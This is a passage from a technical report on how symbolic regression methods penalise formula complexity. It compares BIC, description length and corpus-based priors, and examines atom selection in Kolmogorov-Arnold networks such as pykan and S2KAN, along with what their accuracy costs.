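With 100 data points and a weight of 1, that is 4.6/100 = 0.046, so the atom has to remove about 4.5% of the error. With 1,000 points it has to remove only 0.7%. The table gives the required reduction for other cases. Its last column gives the reduction required under the description length for one more node in a formula with 4 distinct symbols.

| Data points | BIC, weight 1 | BIC, weight 6 | Description length, one node |
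|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5% | 24% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.008% | 0.0003% |

A weight of 6, roughly the value from the quiz for a sine, is a serious obstacle with 100 data points and no obstacle with a million. In the example pair, giving exp and sin a weight of 6 each makes the nested formula weigh 13 and the quadratic 9. If exp(sin(x)) generated the data with a scatter of 0.05, this version of BIC picks the quadratic below about 13,000 measurements and exp(sin(x)) above that, even though the number of measurements doesn't change how easy the quadratic is to read.

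Guimerà and Sales-Pardo consider it an advantage that the penalty loses influence as data accumulate. The prior is fixed while the evidence grows with N, so the evidence eventually outweighs the prior, and the probability that the method finds the true formula approaches one. This is an advantage if the aim is to find the true formula, but not if the penalty is there to keep formulas readable.

Another problem with the weighted version of BIC is that its penalty of w ln N for an atom does not follow from BIC's derivation. The factor ln N comes from uncertainty about the value of a constant, and a sine without a constant has no such uncertainty. Under probability theory, the penalty for a sine belongs in the prior P(f), as a fixed number of nats whose influence fades even faster as N grows.

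*Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (Chung, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a criterion for sparse regression whose penalty keeps its weight relative to the fit term as the number of data points, N, grows. It replaces k ln N, where k is the number of terms, with N ln k, so the score is N ln(MSE × k). At any N, going from one term to two improves the score only if the MSE falls by more than half, and going from nine to ten only if it falls by more than 10%. If complexity weights replaced k, exp(sin(x)) would need an error 31% lower than the quadratic's to win. At a scatter of 0.05 its error is only 0.3% lower, so the quadratic would win at any sample size.

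Chung and colleagues justify the change by saying that AIC and BIC favour ever more complex models as data accumulate, which seems to contradict Guimerà and Sales-Pardo. Both claims can be right, depending on whether the true formula is among the candidates. If it is, a useless extra term lowers N ln(MSE) by only about 1 on average, while BIC's penalty for it keeps growing with the data, so BIC rejects it. If no candidate is exactly true, a more complex formula may be slightly more accurate, and with enough data even a tiny real improvement outweighs the penalty. The criterion of Chung and colleagues has the reverse weakness, because it never admits a true second term that lowers the MSE by only 40%. They report that their method consistently recovered the governing equations of several simulated systems across a range of noise levels and trajectory lengths. This is good evidence that it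 works for similar systems, where the true terms presumably lower the error a lot.

For readability, it makes more sense to require each unit of complexity to remove a fixed percentage of the error, whatever the value of N. PySR's rule of thumb for λ does this, at 10 to 20% per unit. BIC with a weight of 1 is that strict only for datasets of about 10 to 33 points. The right percentage can't be calculated from probability theory, because it depends on how much accuracy the reader would give up for a simpler formula. BIC or the description length can still be used separately to reject formulas that fit noise.

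### Prices from known equations

Desmond shows that minimising description length is equivalent, up to approximations, to using Bayes' theorem with a particular prior, so it still involves a subjective choice. In that prior, −ln P(f) equals the description length of the formula's structure and whole numbers. Anyone who dislikes this prior can replace it, and a natural replacement is one based on which symbols scientists actually use.

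Suppose that, in a collection of equations, one symbol in 5 is a plus sign and one in 50 is a sine. The most efficient code uses −ln(frequency) nats for each symbol, so the penalty is ln 5 = 1.6 nats for a plus sign and ln 50 = 3.9 for a sine, about 2.4 times as much. Because of the logarithm, penalties differ much less than frequencies do. For a sine's penalty to be three times that of a plus sign, as in the hand-set table, sines would have to be one symbol in 125. For the ratio of six in the quiz, they would have to be about one in 16,000. Penalties based on frequency will therefore probably be lower for sines, relative to plus signs, than those in the quiz.

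*A Bayesian machine scientist*, a 2020 paper by a group that included Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, introduced the best-known prior of this kind. According to *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023), the corpus was 4,080 expressions from Wikipedia's list of scientific equations named after people. The cost of a formula is

−ln P(f) = Σ (αₒ nₒ + βₒ nₒ²)

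where nₒ is the number of times that operator o appears. The group fitted α and β so that, without any data, the program produces formulas with about the same operator counts as the corpus. The α of an operator is therefore a complexity weight, and β changes the price when the operator appears repeatedly. This is the weighted penalty from the start of the report, except that the weights come from a corpus instead of a user.

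Operator counts can't distinguish sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) from sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)), since both contain two sines and a plus. Bartlett and colleagues therefore make the probability of each node depend on the node above it. They collected 161 equations: 100 from the Feynman lectures, 20 from other physics textbooks and 41 from pages that Wikipedia's list links to. From these they estimated how often, for example, a sine sits directly inside another sine. If a combination never occurs in the collection, the model falls back on how common the symbol is by itself, so an unfamiliar formula is expensive but not impossible. (This is a Katz back-off model, which comes from language processing.)

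With this prior in place of k ln m, xˣ no longer appeared in the four best formulas for the supernova data. All four were sums of whole-number powers of x, possibly divided by a constant. The best was equivalent to (2x² + 1)/θ₀, and the standard formula came fourth, 1.7 nats behind. This is the clearest case in which a derived penalty leads to simple atoms. But when the treatment of constants was also changed, the top formula raised a constant to the power 1/(θ₁ + 2x), which the paper calls "somewhat unappealing". Each part of that expression is fairly common, and a model that includes only one level of context up the tree can't detect that the combination is odd.

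They also tried the learned prior on five standard test functions, with noise half as large as the spread of y. They listed every formula of up to 8 nodes, so the search could not miss the right one. The plain description length did best overall. It always picked the right formula for data from √x, whereas the learned prior often ranked √x third, frequently behind the more general xᶿ. They suspect this is because the corpus contains more powers than square roots. The learned prior did better on 213.81(1 − e^(−0.547x)), which it found with fewer data points. This curve rises and levels off, a shape used in many sciences.

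The corpus also affects the penalties in unintended ways. The penalty for dividing by a constant is 0.41 nats lower than for multiplying by a constant, which hardly reflects a difference in readability. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, adds that Bartlett and colleagues tested their prior only on choosing from a limited list of formulas, so it is unclear how much the prior would help a real search.

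Frequency is a fair stand-in for familiarity, which was Wetzel's reason for treating sin(x) and exp(x) as normal building blocks. It is a poor guide to how hard a formula is to work out by hand. It also depends on whose equations are in the corpus, and researchers have adapted the prior or tested its effect. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* describes a prior designed for adsorption, the process by which gases stick to surfaces. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023), a study of the very early universe, compares results with and without the learned prior to show how much it mattered.

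Guimerà and Sales-Pardo defend the probabilistic approach with several general arguments. One is that anybody who bets on formulas using degrees of belief that break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. Another is that no other method performs better on average, provided that true formulas arise with the frequencies in the prior. These arguments show how to combine a prior with data, but not which prior to use. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo concede that their prior is in a sense arbitrary, but say its advantage is that everyone can see the assumptions. That is an advantage over a setting hidden in a program's defaults, but it doesn't show that the penalty follows from the mathematics.

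### Tests in genetic programming

PySR uses genetic programming, an evolutionary kind of tree search. Two studies from 2026 tested how well these criteria work with the formulas that genetic programming produces.

Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, tested whether selection criteria could avoid overfitted formulas. They generated 100 noisy data points from each of seven known functions, then randomly altered each true formula and refitted the constants until they had 100 versions that fitted the noisy data better than the truth did. Choosing by description length gave the lowest or nearly the lowest error on new data for six of the seven functions, and it picked the shortest formulas. Description length and BIC were the most likely to find the true formula, though no criterion was best throughout. The set-up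 was favourable because the true formula was always among the candidates and the researchers gave the criteria the true noise level.

BIC's assumptions often fail in real searches. Billa, Guidetti and Mandreoli (2026), in *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression*, point out that the true formula may not be in the search space and that evolved formulas often contain redundant constants. In a·b·x, for instance, a and b act as a single constant, but BIC penalises the formula for two.

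Kronberger and colleagues ran full searches on 34 test problems, including noisy synthetic functions, friction measurements and chemical plant data, with 100 runs on each. They estimated the noise from each formula's own errors and adjusted the description length for redundant constants. They also tested the fractional Bayes factor, which makes Bayesian comparisons less sensitive to the range of values a user allows for each constant. Widening that range from between −1 and 1 to between −10 and 10 can reduce the fit averaged over the allowed values tenfold, although the best fit is unchanged. The fractional Bayes factor avoids this by using a fraction of the information in the data, a tenth when there are 100 points, to estimate a plausible range for the constants, and the rest to compare formulas.

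Description length did well when the search looked for a Pareto front of error and length and the criterion only had to pick one formula from it. Its pick beats AIC's on new data an estimated 89% of the time and BIC's an estimated 73% of the time. The fractional Bayes factor was practically as good, as was BIC with the structure term added, which takes less computation. The structure term therefore seems to explain most of the advantage, and how a criterion penalises constants seems to matter much less.

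The benefit was largest with little data. On a synthetic function with ten inputs, five of which matter, the formulas selected by BIC had a median test R² of −1.63 with 50 training points, against 0.80 for those selected by description length. With 1,000 points both reached about 0.996, as expected from a penalty that matters less as data grows.

This evidence supports penalising length. The structure term in these tests penalised a sine and a plus sign equally, and the researchers measured test error and size, not how well people could read the results.

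The criteria did much worse as the search objective than as a way to pick from a Pareto front. When Kronberger and colleagues compared the two approaches using description length, picking from the front won 76% of the time, and the figures for the fractional Bayes factor and for BIC with a structure term were similar. Minimising description length directly lowered the median R² on the Ripple test function from 0.9998 to 0.887. Early in a search, long formulas are mostly bad, so short ones score better and quickly take over the population. The search then loses the pieces needed to build a better long formula and settles on one that is too simple. A search for a Pareto front keeps some long formulas in the population. Direct minimisation did give a better test R² on a few small real datasets, such as one on sleep apnoea (0.86 against 0.80).

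As a compromise, they also tried a Pareto front of error against the description length's own penalty instead of the number of nodes. The formulas had shorter descriptions but were no more accurate on new data, and the search took more computation. They advise searching with error and plain length, then using one of the criteria to choose a formula at the end.

Some hand-tuning remained. Kronberger and colleagues left constants out of the node and symbol counts because this improved the results slightly. For the example pair, this change alone cuts the advantage of exp(sin(x)) from 11.9 to 7.1 nats, or from 140,000 to 1 to about 1,200 to 1. They also found that changing the structure penalty gave better formulas on individual datasets, but they leave open how to tell in advance whether a dataset needs a larger or smaller one.

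## Choosing simple functions inside a neural network

PySR and similar tools build formulas out of atoms from the start. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) first fits smooth, flexible curves to the data, and a program then replaces each curve with the atom that resembles it most. Often several atoms resemble the same curve about equally well, so a penalty on complicated atoms can decide which one ends up in the formula.

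### How a curve becomes an atom

In an ordinary neural network, each connection multiplies its input by a number, and each node applies a fixed function to the sum. In a KAN, each connection applies its own one-variable function, which changes shape during training, and the nodes only add. If φᵢⱼ is the function on the connection from input i to node j, the value of node j is

yⱼ = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ(xᵢ)

and the values of one layer are the inputs of the next.

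*KAN 2.0* (2024), a paper on using these networks in science, starts from Kolmogorov and Arnold's theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and one-variable functions. Multiplication, for example, can be written as xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. A KAN trained on xy learned this identity, which is hard to recognise from the curves. The researchers therefore added optional nodes that multiply, and a network with one such node learned xy as a plain product.

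Each function starts as a spline, a chain of short cubic pieces joined smoothly. A spline can take almost any shape, but a person can't write it down as a short formula. The open-source program pykan therefore goes through the connections one at a time. For every atom f in its dictionary, it looks for the constants a, b, c and d that make c·f(ax + b) + d match the curve as closely as possible, and records the R² of the match.

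The four constants let an atom represent many functions besides the one it is named after. For instance, the quadratic 1 + x + x²/2 from the example pair equals ½(x + 1)² + ½, so the single atom x² can represent it.

The page *kan package* in pykan's documentation demonstrates replacing a network's learned curves with simple functions, using data from exp(sin(πx) + y²). The network begins with two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, which makes 15 curves. Training and pruning (deleting nodes that contribute little) leave three curves, one for x, one for y, and one that turns the sum of the first two into the output. The correct functions for these are sine, square and exponential, respectively.

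This early version of pykan simply takes the atom with the highest R². The documentation runs it once with the full dictionary and once with a dictionary that contains only exp, sin and x²:

| Curve | Right atom | Best of full dictionary | R² | Best of exp, sin, x² | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From x | sin | sin | 0.9995 | sin | 0.9994 |
| From y | x² | cosh | 0.9978 | x² | 0.9963 |
| From the sum | exp | arctan | 0.9997 | exp | 0.9980 |

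With the full dictionary, two of the three atoms are wrong. The hyperbolic cosine, cosh(y), is the average of e^y and e^(−y). It is a mild mistake because it is almost a parabola near zero. The arctangent is a worse mistake. It can follow the exponential for x and y between −1 and 1, where the output runs from about 0.4 to 7.4, but further out it levels off while the exponential keeps growing.

The small dictionary gives the right formula, and R² falls by less than 0.002 on each curve, but the person who left cosh and arctan out of the dictionary already knew that formula.

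### A score that mixes fit and simplicity

Later versions of pykan don't need such a hand-picked dictionary. Each atom has a complexity C, a fixed number stored with it in the dictionary, and pykan picks the atom with the lowest

score = 0.8 × C + 0.2 × log₂(1.00001 − R²)

The logarithm measures, in bits, how much of the curve's variation the atom leaves unexplained, so halving the unexplained share lowers it by one bit. The extra 0.00001 keeps the logarithm finite when the fit is perfect. The 0.8 is a default that users can change, and if they set it to 0, the program ranks atoms by fit alone.

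In the example, cosh leaves a share of 0.0022 unexplained and x² leaves 0.0037, which is −8.8 bits against −8.1. The better fit of cosh is therefore worth only 0.15 points, less than the price of a fifth of a unit of complexity. Suppose that x² has complexity 2 and cosh has complexity 3:

| Atom | 0.8 × complexity | 0.2 × bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1.60 | −1.61 | −0.01 |
| cosh | 2.40 | −1.76 | 0.64 |

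x² scores better than cosh. The two R² values come from separate training runs, but in a pykan tutorial that fits both functions to the same curve, x² needs an even smaller advantage in complexity, about 0.09. By the same calculation, exp beats arctan if it is at least 0.7 units less complex. So a table that rates x² one unit below cosh, and exp one unit below arctan, would correct both mistakes without removing any functions from the dictionary.

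The default weight on complexity is very high. One unit of complexity counts as much as four bits of fit, so an atom that is one unit more complex than another is preferred only if it leaves less than a sixteenth as much unexplained. The fit part of the score ranges from 0 for an atom that explains nothing to −3.3 for a perfect one, so a difference of 4.2 units in complexity outweighs any difference in fit.

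This can lead pykan to choose a straight line over an exponential that fits better. On evenly spread data, a line fits the exponential in this example with an R² of about 0.87, compared with 0.998 for exp. pykan would still choose the line if exp were rated more than about 1.5 units more complex. In the hand-set table described earlier, a variable has a complexity of 1 and an exponential 4, so with those numbers pykan would return the line. Users can set a minimum R², below which pykan keeps the spline, but the default is zero.

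### The near-tie objection

Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, think that scores of this kind lead to systematic errors. Because the data cover a bounded range, several atoms, each with four free constants, can fit a curve almost equally well. A hand-assigned penalty can then determine which atom is chosen, regardless of how well the whole network predicts, and it can favour a less heavily penalised atom from the wrong family.

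They also object that the costs depend on the dictionary and on how a function is written. For example, sine and cosine are the same atom once a shift is allowed, since cos(x) = sin(x + π/2), so any difference between their costs would reflect only the notation.

Near-ties between atoms are easy to find. The pykan tutorial *Example 4* uses the same function, exp(sin(πx) + y²), and compares atoms after a short training run. The sin atom matched the outer curve best, with an R² of 0.9996, followed by x² with 0.9992. The correct atom, exp, came tenth with 0.9914, and 1/√x, in fifteenth place, still reached 0.983.

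A complexity penalty makes this case worse. For exp to rank first, it would have to be about 1.1 units less complex than sin and 0.9 units less complex than x², and hardly anybody would rate an exponential as simpler than a square. With complexities of 2 for a square, 3 for a sine and 4 for an exponential, pykan's score ranks x² first of the three and exp last. Sovrano and colleagues worry about this outcome, where a simpler but wrong function is chosen.

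The main problem in that tutorial was too little training. After 20 more steps, the network's error had fallen from about 0.15 to 0.005, and the correct atom had the highest R² on all three curves. On the outer curve, exp had an R² of 0.999999, while tanh was second with 0.99992. Ranking by fit alone was then enough to identify the correct atoms. A strong penalty could still have led to a wrong choice, because pykan would select an atom that fits as well as tanh did if it were 0.8 units less complex than exp.

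More training doesn't help when the data cover too narrow a range. The tutorial also trains a one-curve network on sin(πx). With x between −1 and 1, sin has an R² of 0.99998 and the runner-up has 0.92. With x between −0.1 and 0.1, sin, arctan, tanh, x and |x| all have an R² above 0.99997. The fits for x and |x| tie because a shifted |x| is a straight line on that interval. The line would score best if it were just 0.2 units less complex than a sine.

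I doubt that choosing the line over the sine is always a mistake. Between −0.1 and 0.1 the line predicts about as well and is easier to read, but it is the wrong choice for someone who wants to know what happens at x = 1.

The penalty is clearly useful in another of the tutorial's tests. On data from e^x, the R² values of exp and cosh agree to fourteen decimal places, because cosh(x + 10) is half of e^(x + 10) plus a negligible term. Fit can't separate the two atoms, so simplicity is the only reason to prefer exp. The tutorial also mixes x² and e^x in eleven proportions, from all e^x to all x². For seven of them, the best-fitting atom is cosh, which isn't in the mixture.

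### Scoring an atom by the whole network's loss

Sovrano and colleagues set pykan's simplicity weight to zero and change how an atom earns its place. Their main method, greedy in-context symbolic regression, starts from a trained KAN and works as follows:

1. Pick the most important curve that is still a spline.
2. Replace it with one atom from the dictionary, train the whole network for 100 more steps, and record the error on held-out data.
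3. Undo the change and repeat step 2 for every other atom.
4. Keep the atom that gave the lowest error, then go back to step 1.

An atom that matches the curve well but disrupts the rest of the network scores poorly in step 2. The continued training also lets the other curves adjust to the new atom before the program scores it.

The tutorial gives an example of why this helps. Once the three right atoms were in place, more training reduced the network's error to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. When the tutorial replaced x² with cosh, the error stuck at about 1.3 × 10⁻³, some six million times higher, even though cosh matched the single curve almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99999.

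The tutorial's data had no noise, however. With a measurement scatter of 0.05, the noise variance is about 1,500 times the average squared error that cosh causes, so a few hundred measurements would be too few to choose between the two atoms, however the program scored them. The choice then has to be made on other grounds, and a small extra penalty on cosh seems as good a way as any.

Sovrano and colleagues ran their comparison on ten equations from the Feynman collection, with up to 2,000 training points each and a dictionary of 25 atoms. The baseline matches each curve separately, as pykan does, also with the simplicity weight at zero. They varied the network's width, the strength of the regularisation (a general penalty on the network's connections during training) and the number of pruning rounds, one at a time, and took the median test error over all the settings.

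The greedy method, in one of two versions, had the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations. On those seven, its median error was 63% to 99.8% lower than the baseline's, and the difference was statistically significant on six. The baseline was also erratic. On one equation, when only the random seed changed, its test error averaged 1,310 with a standard deviation of 2,210, while the greedy method's averaged 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.39.

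On the other three equations, matching each curve separately worked best, using a network that builds its curves from bell-shaped functions instead of splines. So the shape of the learned curves matters as well as how a program picks the atoms.

These results support judging atoms inside the network, but they provide little evidence about the penalty because every run had the simplicity weight switched off. Sovrano and colleagues argue that hand-assigned penalties lead to wrong choices, but they did not measure how often this happens or whether adding a small penalty to the whole-network score would help. They accept that someone with a well-defined preference for certain functions could add it. They measured success by test error, and although they inspected the recovered formulas, they did not count how many had the right atoms.

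Another drawback is computing time. Each curve takes 2,500 training steps (100 for each of 25 atoms), while one stage of ordinary training in the same experiments takes 200. The experiments also included a version meant to save time, in which each connection holds a weighted mixture of all 25 atoms. Training shifts the weight towards the atoms that help, and the program gradually discards the rest. The results were mixed. With the shared settings, this version produced no usable run on two of the ten equations, possibly because the program discarded atoms before the weights had settled.

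### Functions that no single atom can match

All of these methods choose from a list, which may not include the right function. If nothing on the list comes close, the user will notice the poor fit. In the tutorial *Example 5*, the curve is a Bessel function, which pykan's default dictionary lacks. The best match is a bell curve with an R² of only 0.71, and the user can fix this by adding the Bessel function to the dictionary.

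*KAN 2.0* describes a subtler case. The researchers trained a KAN to learn the Lagrangian of a moving particle, a function from which physicists derive its equation of motion. For a particle near the speed of light, the part that depends on the velocity v (in units of the speed of light) is

(1 − v²)^(−1/2) − 1

This is a composition that squares v and then takes one over the square root of what is left. The program couldn't find it because it searched only for single simple functions, scored by fit and simplicity. The same search did find the other part of the Lagrangian, a straight line. In an easier problem, a swinging pendulum, it ranked the right functions, a cosine and a square, first.

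The researchers got further by using their own knowledge to assume that the first step was a square. They built a small network with two functions in a row, fixed the first as x² and trained only the second. The right atom, 1/√x, then appeared among the five best candidates, but √x fitted slightly better. They chose 1/√x because kinetic energy must grow without limit as the particle approaches the speed of light, and √x doesn't do that.

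A complexity weight would have helped little here, since a square root and its reciprocal are about equally hard to read, so the choice was made on physical grounds. The missing composition is also a drawback of allowing only simple atoms one at a time. The function exp(sin(x)) from the example pair would cause the same trouble on a single connection, and between −0.5 and 0.5 the atom x² would match it so closely that nobody could tell them apart from the fit.

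### Gates: choosing atoms during training

Replacing curves after training has a basic weakness, which is that nothing in the training encourages the curves to look like atoms. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, put the atoms into the network from the beginning. In their method, S2KAN, the function on each connection is a sum over the whole dictionary plus a spline,

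φ(x) = Σ zₘ cₘ ψₘ(x) + z₀ × spline(x)

where ψₘ is an atom, cₘ its coefficient and zₘ a gate that is either open (1) or closed (0). The spline has a single gate of its own, z₀. If the atoms can't express a curve, the network can keep the spline.

Ordinary training makes small adjustments, which isn't possible with a switch that is either on or off. S2KAN therefore uses random gates. Each gate has a learned number α. At every training step, the program adds random noise to α and converts the result to a value from 0 to 1, which is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. The probability p that the gate is not fully closed rises smoothly with α, so training can adjust it. With the published settings, p starts at about 0.83 for the atoms and about 0.65 for the splines. After training, a gate stays open if p is above one half.

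The network minimises

½ ln(MSE) + β × k × ln(n) / (2n), with k = Σ wₘ pₘ

where n is the number of data points, wₘ is the complexity weight of an atom, and k is therefore the expected total weight of the open gates over the whole network. At β = 1 this is essentially the weighted Bayesian information criterion from the previous section, divided by 2n. Bagrow and Bongard say that β, the penalty strength, may need adjusting from problem to problem.

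The penalty pushes each α down with a force proportional to

wₘ × pₘ × (1 − pₘ)

The penalty's push on a gate is strongest at p = ½ and fades as p approaches 0 or 1. It also grows with the weight. If the data had no effect on the gates, plain gradient descent would close a gate with weight 6 in a sixth of the steps it takes to close one with weight 1. S2KAN uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales every push to a similar size, so the speed-up should be smaller in practice. The weight then matters mostly when fitting the data favours keeping a gate open, because it sets how much an atom must improve the fit to be kept.

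The break-even point is the same as for the weighted information criterion, multiplied by β. With β = 1 and 800 fitting points, the number in three of the paper's real datasets, an atom of weight 1 has to reduce the error by about 0.8% to break even, and an atom of weight 15 by about 12%.

This rule is much gentler than pykan's default, which requires one extra unit of complexity to remove about 94% of what a simpler atom leaves unexplained. S2KAN also measures the error of the whole network, as Sovrano and colleagues recommend. A weight of 1 or 2 can still decide near-ties, but only when the atoms change the network's error by amounts that differ by about a percent.

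### Which weights to use

Bagrow and Bongard suggest several ways to set the weights:

- the same weight for every atom;
- 1 + log₂(d + 1) for a polynomial of degree d;
- a weight proportional to the computing needed to evaluate the atom;
- weights tuned by hand.

The degree rule gives 1 for a constant, 2 for x, 2.6 for x², 3 for x³ and 4 for x⁷. The weights rise slowly, which seems reasonable, since x⁷ is not seven times as hard to read as x. But a sine has no degree, so the rule can't be used to compare it with a square. One alternative is to count the operations a computer needs, which is one multiplication for a square and usually ten or more operations for a sine. This ranks the sine as more complex, as the quiz by Virgolin and colleagues would, though processor time has little to do with how easy a formula is to read.

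None of this has been tested. In the experiments, every atom has weight 1, whether it is x, an exponential or a sine. Only the spline has a larger weight, 15, for its 13 coefficients and two scale factors. Bagrow and Bongard did not pursue other schemes, though they write that these might be worth trying. S2KAN's results are therefore evidence about preferring atoms to splines, but not about preferring simple atoms to complicated ones.

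The spline's weight seems to have an effect. On the four real datasets, Bagrow and Bongard trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data) before switching on the penalty. The gate probabilities then fell faster for splines than for atoms. The spline probabilities fell almost to zero on the concrete strength and power plant output datasets, but some splines remained on the datasets for aircraft wing noise and the critical temperature of superconductors. This fits the idea that a larger weight closes a gate faster, although splines differ from atoms in more than their weight.

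Equal weights also affect the formulas. Each connection could use sines and cosines at two frequencies as well as atoms such as x, x² and √x. In the concrete networks, the median number of open gates was 40 for sines and cosines and 35 for all other atoms combined.

One of those networks models the strength of concrete, which increases with age at a slowing rate. The most influential part of the network combines a linear function of the logarithm of age with two sine or cosine terms, and the result rises smoothly within the range of the data. Bagrow and Bongard warn that the trigonometric terms don't mean the strength oscillates, though a reader could easily think so, and that the curve isn't guaranteed to keep rising beyond the data.

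A higher weight for sines might have prevented this. With the 659 fitting points in the concrete data, a sine of weight 6 would have to remove 5.7% of the error to stay, instead of 1%. One more run of the same code would show whether the logarithm and the square root would then be enough, and how much the error would rise.

S2KAN and the mixture network of Sovrano and colleagues both train with the whole dictionary in place. The mixture network must end with one atom per connection and does not penalise any atom. S2KAN penalises each atom but can keep several on a connection, or none. This makes S2KAN more flexible, but a connection with three atoms is harder to read than a connection with one.

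S2KAN's spline can also help identify a function missing from the dictionary. Bagrow and Bongard trained the network on sin(x)/x after removing 1/x from its dictionary. In three of five runs, the remaining spline learned 1/x almost exactly, so comparing it with a wider list of functions would identify 1/x. The splines of an ordinary KAN never matched 1/x this closely.

### Symbolic fidelity

A network can predict well even when none of its curves resembles a function a person could name. For example, an ordinary KAN trained on sin(x)/x multiplied two curves whose product was accurate, but neither was a sine or a reciprocal. Bagrow and Bongard therefore measure symbolic fidelity, the share of a network's active curves that a short formula can match.

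To compute it, they first set aside curves that hardly vary, such as those contributing less than 1% of the variance at the node they feed. They then fit each remaining curve with a sum of at most J atoms, each with its own scale and shift. The atoms are x, x² and sin for the real datasets. A curve counts if the error of the fit is at most a fraction ε of the curve's standard deviation, or equivalently if R² is at least 1 − ε². So ε = 0.1 requires an R² of at least 0.99, and ε = 0.01 requires at least 0.9999.

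The table gives the median fidelity over 30 networks for each dataset, for the strictest and the loosest of the six settings they tried.

| Dataset | KAN, one atom, R² ≥ 0.9999 | S2KAN, same | KAN, three atoms, R² ≥ 0.99 | S2KAN, same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing noise | 10.5% | 22.4% | 59.6% | 91.3% |
| Concrete | 0% | 77.8% | 83.2% | 94.4% |
| Power plant | 0% | 35.5% | 74.5% | 92.9% |
| Superconductors | 0% | 19.4% | 33.9% | 65.9% |

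S2KAN has the higher fidelity throughout, and its test accuracy is close to that of the ordinary KAN. Part of the fidelity gap arises because the atoms in the test overlap with those in S2KAN's dictionary, so a curve that S2KAN made from one sine passes automatically. Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge this and describe the measure as relative to a declared list of functions.

Near-ties are a problem here too, because fidelity measures whether some short formula fits, not whether it is the right one. In pykan's example, all three curves would pass an R² threshold of 0.99 and fail one of 0.9999, whether the program had chosen exp and x² or arctan and cosh. Three atoms with free scales and shifts can also fit quite unusual curves. Bagrow and Bongard checked for one possible problem, large terms that nearly cancel, and found that ruling it out left 94.7% of the scores unchanged.

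A useless network can also have a fidelity of 100%. On one benchmark function, 2 sin(x)cos(y), S2KAN networks without a hidden layer closed every gate, so they gave the same output for every input. Their fidelity was 100% by convention because they had no active curves left to test.

For someone who wants to read the result, the main limitation is that fidelity applies to one curve at a time. In the concrete network, 94% of the curves pass the loosest test, but there is a median of 61 active curves and about 75 open gates. Written out as one formula, the network would have well over a hundred nodes, several times the longest formula in the quiz by Virgolin and colleagues. Both *KAN 2.0* and Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge that as a network grows, people may lose track of what the curves do together even if they can still understand each one. A low weight on simple atoms does not prevent this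 unless the penalty also keeps the number of curves small.

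## How much accuracy is given up

A penalty on complex building blocks is worth having only if the formulas it selects predict nearly as well as the ones it rejects. Researchers have measured this loss of accuracy for different kinds of penalty. Some methods penalise every term or node, others penalise a spline more than an atom, and others penalise a sine more than a square. The losses can differ a lot. For example, dropping a useless term does not reduce accuracy, while replacing a sine with a polynomial may reduce it a lot.

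### Atoms instead of splines

S2KAN, the network with gates, gives a spline a penalty of 15 and any atom a penalty of 1. Comparing it with an ordinary KAN therefore shows roughly how much accuracy is lost by preferring atoms to splines. Bagrow and Bongard trained both networks on their four real datasets, with ten random splits and three random starts per split. The table gives the medians on test data. The error is the square root of the MSE, and the active functions are the connections that a network still uses after training.

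| Dataset | R², KAN | R², S2KAN | Error, KAN | Error, S2KAN | Active functions, KAN | Active functions, S2KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing noise | 0.911 | 0.912 | 2.05 dB | 2.02 dB | 30 | 26 |
| Concrete | 0.915 | 0.894 | 4.90 MPa | 5.27 MPa | 448 | 61 |
| Power plant | 0.932 | 0.937 | 4.41 MW | 4.19 MW | 25 | 16 |
| Superconductors | 0.696 | 0.682 | 18.80 K | 19.51 K | 30 | 16 |

S2KAN was slightly more accurate on wing noise and power plant output. Its error was about 4% higher on superconductors and 8% higher on concrete, where it needed about a seventh as many functions.

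The ordinary KAN minimises the MSE, whereas S2KAN minimises its logarithm. When Bagrow and Bongard trained the ordinary KAN on the logarithm too, its error on concrete fell to 4.69 MPa, and S2KAN's error was about 12% higher than that. With the same change, the two networks tied on wing noise.

The atoms don't seem to cause the loss. A version of S2KAN without any splines had about 3% more error than the full version on wing noise and superconductors, about the same error on power plant output, and slightly less on concrete. A version with only splines, under the same penalty, had more error than the full version on all four datasets, including 40% more on concrete. The penalty strength matters more. Going from no penalty to the standard strength cut the number of parameters by 85 to 99%. It raised the error on wing noise and concrete, hardly changed it on superconductors, and lowered it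 on power plant output. At a hundred times the standard strength, almost every gate had closed by the end of training and the predictions were poor.

On data without noise, the ordinary KAN has a clearer lead. Bagrow and Bongard used ten textbook functions, such as x³ + x² + x, with three network shapes each. The ordinary KAN's median error was within 1% of the output's standard deviation in 29 of the 30 cases, and S2KAN's in 23. The typical error was 0.04% for the ordinary KAN and 0.44% for S2KAN, both too small to see on a plot. The worst case was sin(x²)cos(x) − 1, which the ordinary KAN fitted almost perfectly. S2KAN's median R² on that function was 0.95 in one of the larger network shapes and 0.80 in the other.

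### What the average error leaves out

Concrete gets stronger with age. Bagrow and Bongard took 181 recipes, changed only the age, and checked whether the predicted strength ever fell by more than 1 MPa. Ordinary KANs had the lower average error, but the median one wrongly predicted such a fall for 63.5% of the recipes, compared with 8.8% for the median S2KAN network.

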